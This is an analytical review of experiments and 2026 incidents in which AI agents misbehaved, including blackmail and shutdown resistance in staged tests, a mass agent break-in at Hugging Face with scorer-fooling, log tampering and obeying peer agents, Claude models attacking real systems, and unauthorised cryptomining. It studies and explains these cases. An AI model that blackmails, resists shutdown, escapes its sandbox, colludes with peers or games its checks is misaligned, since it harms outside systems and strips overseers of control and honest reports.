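An agent that breaks into a computer may be following instructions, removing an obstacle to its task, or pursuing a goal for its own sake. The log of its actions can look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation, as with the mouse and the moved cheese. For example, an agent that resists shutdown only to finish its work should stop resisting once the work is done. Researchers have run staged tests like this since 2025, and in 2026 they also had real break-ins to study.

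### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known of these tests, in which a model handles email for a fictional company. In the version described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Claude could work out from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues tried the scenario on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

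The prompt also gave the model a goal, promoting American industrial competitiveness, which the company's new management was abandoning. The model could have used blackmail to pursue that goal. To check, the researchers removed the conflict over goals and kept only the threat of replacement, and some models still blackmailed the supervisor. When they removed the threat as well, the models did their work normally. Of all the staged tests, the version with only the threat gives the best evidence for an aim that nobody assigned.

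It is still weak evidence, because the emails gave the model a secret, a deadline and little else to work with. Anyone who had read a few thrillers could guess the next scene, and so could a model that was portraying a character. But the simplest version of that explanation has trouble with another result. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. A model that was merely enjoying a harmless fiction should have done the reverse. (The researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached, so the belief may not have caused the difference.)

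### Shutting down in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a simpler test in 2025. Thirteen models had to request and solve maths problems one at a time. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

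Palisade then added a line to the user's message telling the model to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered its resistance to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The two accounts probably describe different versions of the test, since Palisade found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message.

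Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting in the same setup. The model seemed to be misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job, and it stopped resisting when the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that three leading models also stopped resisting when the prompt explained that their developers would wipe them and install a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist after reading that. Palisade's researchers also think that a drive to complete the task explains most of what they saw, though they doubt that unclear wording explains all of it.

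Thorstad reasonably warns against inferring much about catastrophes from this experiment, because it used one task, involved no serious harm, and found stubborn resistance mainly in one model. But the results for three models do show that an agent will sometimes remove an obstacle to its work without anyone suggesting it.

Tests on newer models have given mixed results. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. The team added that companies' real prompts rarely contain such language. Researchers at the University of California also left it out, but Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had had positive interactions. This is hard to explain as a way for Gemini to finish its own task. A second Fortune article (2026) reports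 a suggestion from the researchers that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, which would fit the role-play account.

### What the agents wanted at Hugging Face

The incident Suleyman described in his essay began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it and intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Many got around both restrictions, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

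OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing the benchmark, and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and hoped to find out at Hugging Face how it worked. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer. The scorer was the main motive for about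 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks. The incident is unusually informative about their goal because it separated getting the flag, solving the task honestly and receiving a passing score, which normally occur together. The agents already had the flag, so getting it wasn't their goal. Many thought that an honest solution was impossible, and most of their effort no longer went into finding one. A wish for a passing score, together with a false belief about how to get one, predicts their behavior very well, which makes the incident a strong example for interpretationists.

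Agents also sometimes considered whether a plan was likely to succeed. One agent had prepared a trick to help it pass. Near the end of its run, it wrote that the trick would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%, then removed the trick. This behavior is hard to reconcile with Newport's claim that nothing in such a system compares steps with an aim.

### Helping the others

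The agents also took risks to help one another, which a wish for a good score doesn't fully explain. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs and from which only the other agents could learn. One agreed even though it still had a very large budget for further work. It reasoned that its own prospects were already close to nil because it had seen its flag too early. This is some evidence against the view that these systems have a strong drive to survive.

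A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks, so the agents may have treated messages from others as instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Its goal at that point came from another agent, rather than from its user or itself.

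The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, though a few refused. In another case, one agent asked permission to email the owner of a dataset, and a second agent forbade it because this would be manipulating a real person. Such objections rarely stopped the agents' activity. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered reporting the activity to a human, but none that reported it.

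At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations. Suleyman says the agents did this to hide what they had done. The investigators add that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

### Agents that rarely gave up

OpenAI explains the incident mainly by the agents' persistence. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in any of OpenAI's tests before the incident, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board. They rarely gave up,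 and they tried less and less acceptable methods as the acceptable ones ran out.

Training had encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with an exact time on it, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent gained control of part of its environment that it wasn't supposed to touch, changed the time and received its reward. The reward made later agents slightly more likely to do the same. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs that produced the main model involved. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published the same month as the attack, OpenAI had already warned that persistence gives a long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

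The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during the same benchmark, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness that its customers use. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it also shows that much of the good behaviour came from that setup rather than from the model's weights.

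The investigators acknowledge several limits to their work. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and may have deliberately misled the investigators, although nobody caught them doing so. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification of motives closely. They also couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers.

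Wijk and colleagues add that OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and that METR's need for good relations with AI companies affected some drafting decisions. They received no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt. Readers therefore can't check for themselves whether the instructions were unclear, though the investigators say the prompt plainly told agents to use only the intended weakness.

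### Claude and the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its own models broke into outside systems. Each model was taking a hacking test that its prompt described as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the work to continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to escape oversight.

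In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. It needed an email address to register there and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free email service and went back to its task. This is a very clear example of seeking resources as a means to an end, because the model stopped looking for money once it found a way to do without it.

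Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value, but now says it shouldn't have. When researchers showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems, while the original had classified only 1% that way. Anthropic also found hints in the model's internal activity of doubts that it didn't write down, but calls this evidence weak.

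The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with small changes to what it had just read.

- **Stronger signs that the internet was real.** At one point these raised the share of runs in which the model admitted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It attacked about as often as before.
- **A flat statement that the target was a live system on the public internet.** The model always gave up that way of publishing the program, although in 22% of runs it went looking for a simulated alternative.
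- **A reminder to leave alone any system that the task didn't name.** The model stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

In another incident, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target halfway through and started attacking neighbouring systems. When the researchers reran it with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing the target. A system with a goal of its own would have had little reason to quit so readily. In the original incident, the model also stopped by itself after recognising the name of a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

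In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic was assessing its own products, so METR's independent investigation of the same incidents will be a useful check.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the case that sounds most like an AI with plans of its own. While a coding agent called ROME was being trained with reinforcement learning, the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an outside attacker, but the alerts coincided with when the agent was running code. They report that it had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency,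 although no prompt had asked for either.

The paper calls this an "instrumental" side effect of training, but doesn't explain what the mining was a means to. Coins wouldn't have helped the agent pass a programming test, and mining took computing power away from its own training. Mythos 5, by contrast, had a specific purchase in mind. The agent may have been trying out commands at random, or copying the many mining scripts found online. It might also have installed a program with a miner hidden inside, a common trick among criminals. The paper describes the episode only briefly and doesn't include the agent's reasoning, so it is good evidence that unauthorised mining took place, but not that the agent wanted money.

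### Four explanations and what they predict

People explain these cases in four main ways. Training may have made the agents persistent, they may have been playing a role, their instructions may have been unclear, or they may have worked out that breaking a rule would help them reach a goal. Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers change the task, the wording or the chance that someone is watching.

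| Explanation | A different task | Different wording | More or less observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence from training | Worse behaviour on impossible tasks, better if stopping is acceptable | A reminder helps, but the effect fades as the agent works on | Little change |
| Role play | Worse behaviour if the situation resembles a familiar story | A new description of the character changes a lot, even with the same task | Change only if the character would care about being watched |
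| Unclear instructions | No problem where the instructions don't conflict | A clear rule solves the problem for good | No change |
| Instrumental reasoning | The behaviour stops when it no longer helps | A new goal changes the behaviour, while a ban may be one more obstacle | Concealment from whoever could prevent success |

Unclear instructions explain the resistance in the shutdown tests well, since clearer instructions nearly always ended it. They don't explain the Hugging Face attack, in which agents wrote that they were breaking the rules and carried on. They also don't explain why Mythos 5 obeyed a clear reminder and then drifted back to its attack a few turns later.

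Persistence explains that drift, the concentration on unsolved tasks, and the research model's readiness to quit when it could. But persistence alone would make an agent try harder at everything, so it doesn't explain why the agents at OpenAI hid their cheating from the scorer but made little effort to hide it from people. Instrumental reasoning does, because the agents thought that the scorer could fail them and gave little sign of expecting people to intervene. Anthropic found a weaker effect of observation in Mythos 5, which admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when it was promised that its operators wouldn't read the reply, and in 13% otherwise. The two explanations complement each other, since persistence concerns how long an agent keeps trying and instrumental reasoning concerns how it chooses what to try next.

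Role play is the hardest explanation to test, because almost any behaviour suits some character. The blackmail scenario gives it some support, as do the agents that began to call themselves a "swarm" after they met. The large effect of OpenAI's customer-facing setup also fits, but that setup also includes instructions to stay within bounds, which would help under any of the four explanations. To separate role play from the others, someone would have to rerun the Hugging Face attack with only the character description changed. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this while the main model is unavailable.

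### Aims that last beyond one task

The real incidents show that language-model agents can pursue an assigned goal for hours or days, change their methods when one fails, and use means nobody authorised. These agents have goals in the broad sense, and they pursue them far more capably than a thermostat does. Whether a model has aims it carries from one task to the next is a separate question.

The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a larger budget and went on to direct hundreds of others. The project therefore continued after the first agent's part in it ended. This doesn't show that the second agent inherited the first one's goals, because OpenAI had given both the same assignment and they were connected only by a set of notes.

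Some of the agents' behaviour may also have carried over through the model's weights. OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected system at the start of July, and new agents set up another within days. The main model had trained while agents were using such boards, and some of this behaviour had earned rewards. So the model probably had a lasting tendency to look for other agents when it got stuck. This tendency isn't yet an aim, because the model may look for other agents only as a way to complete its task.

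The best hint of a goal beyond the assigned task comes from the analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack. Of these, 66 were interested in gaining access or credentials for general use, beyond what their own task needed. OpenAI also says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how this behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A direct test would be to give the same model a series of easy, unrelated tasks, leave some credentials within reach, and see whether it collects them when it has no use for them.
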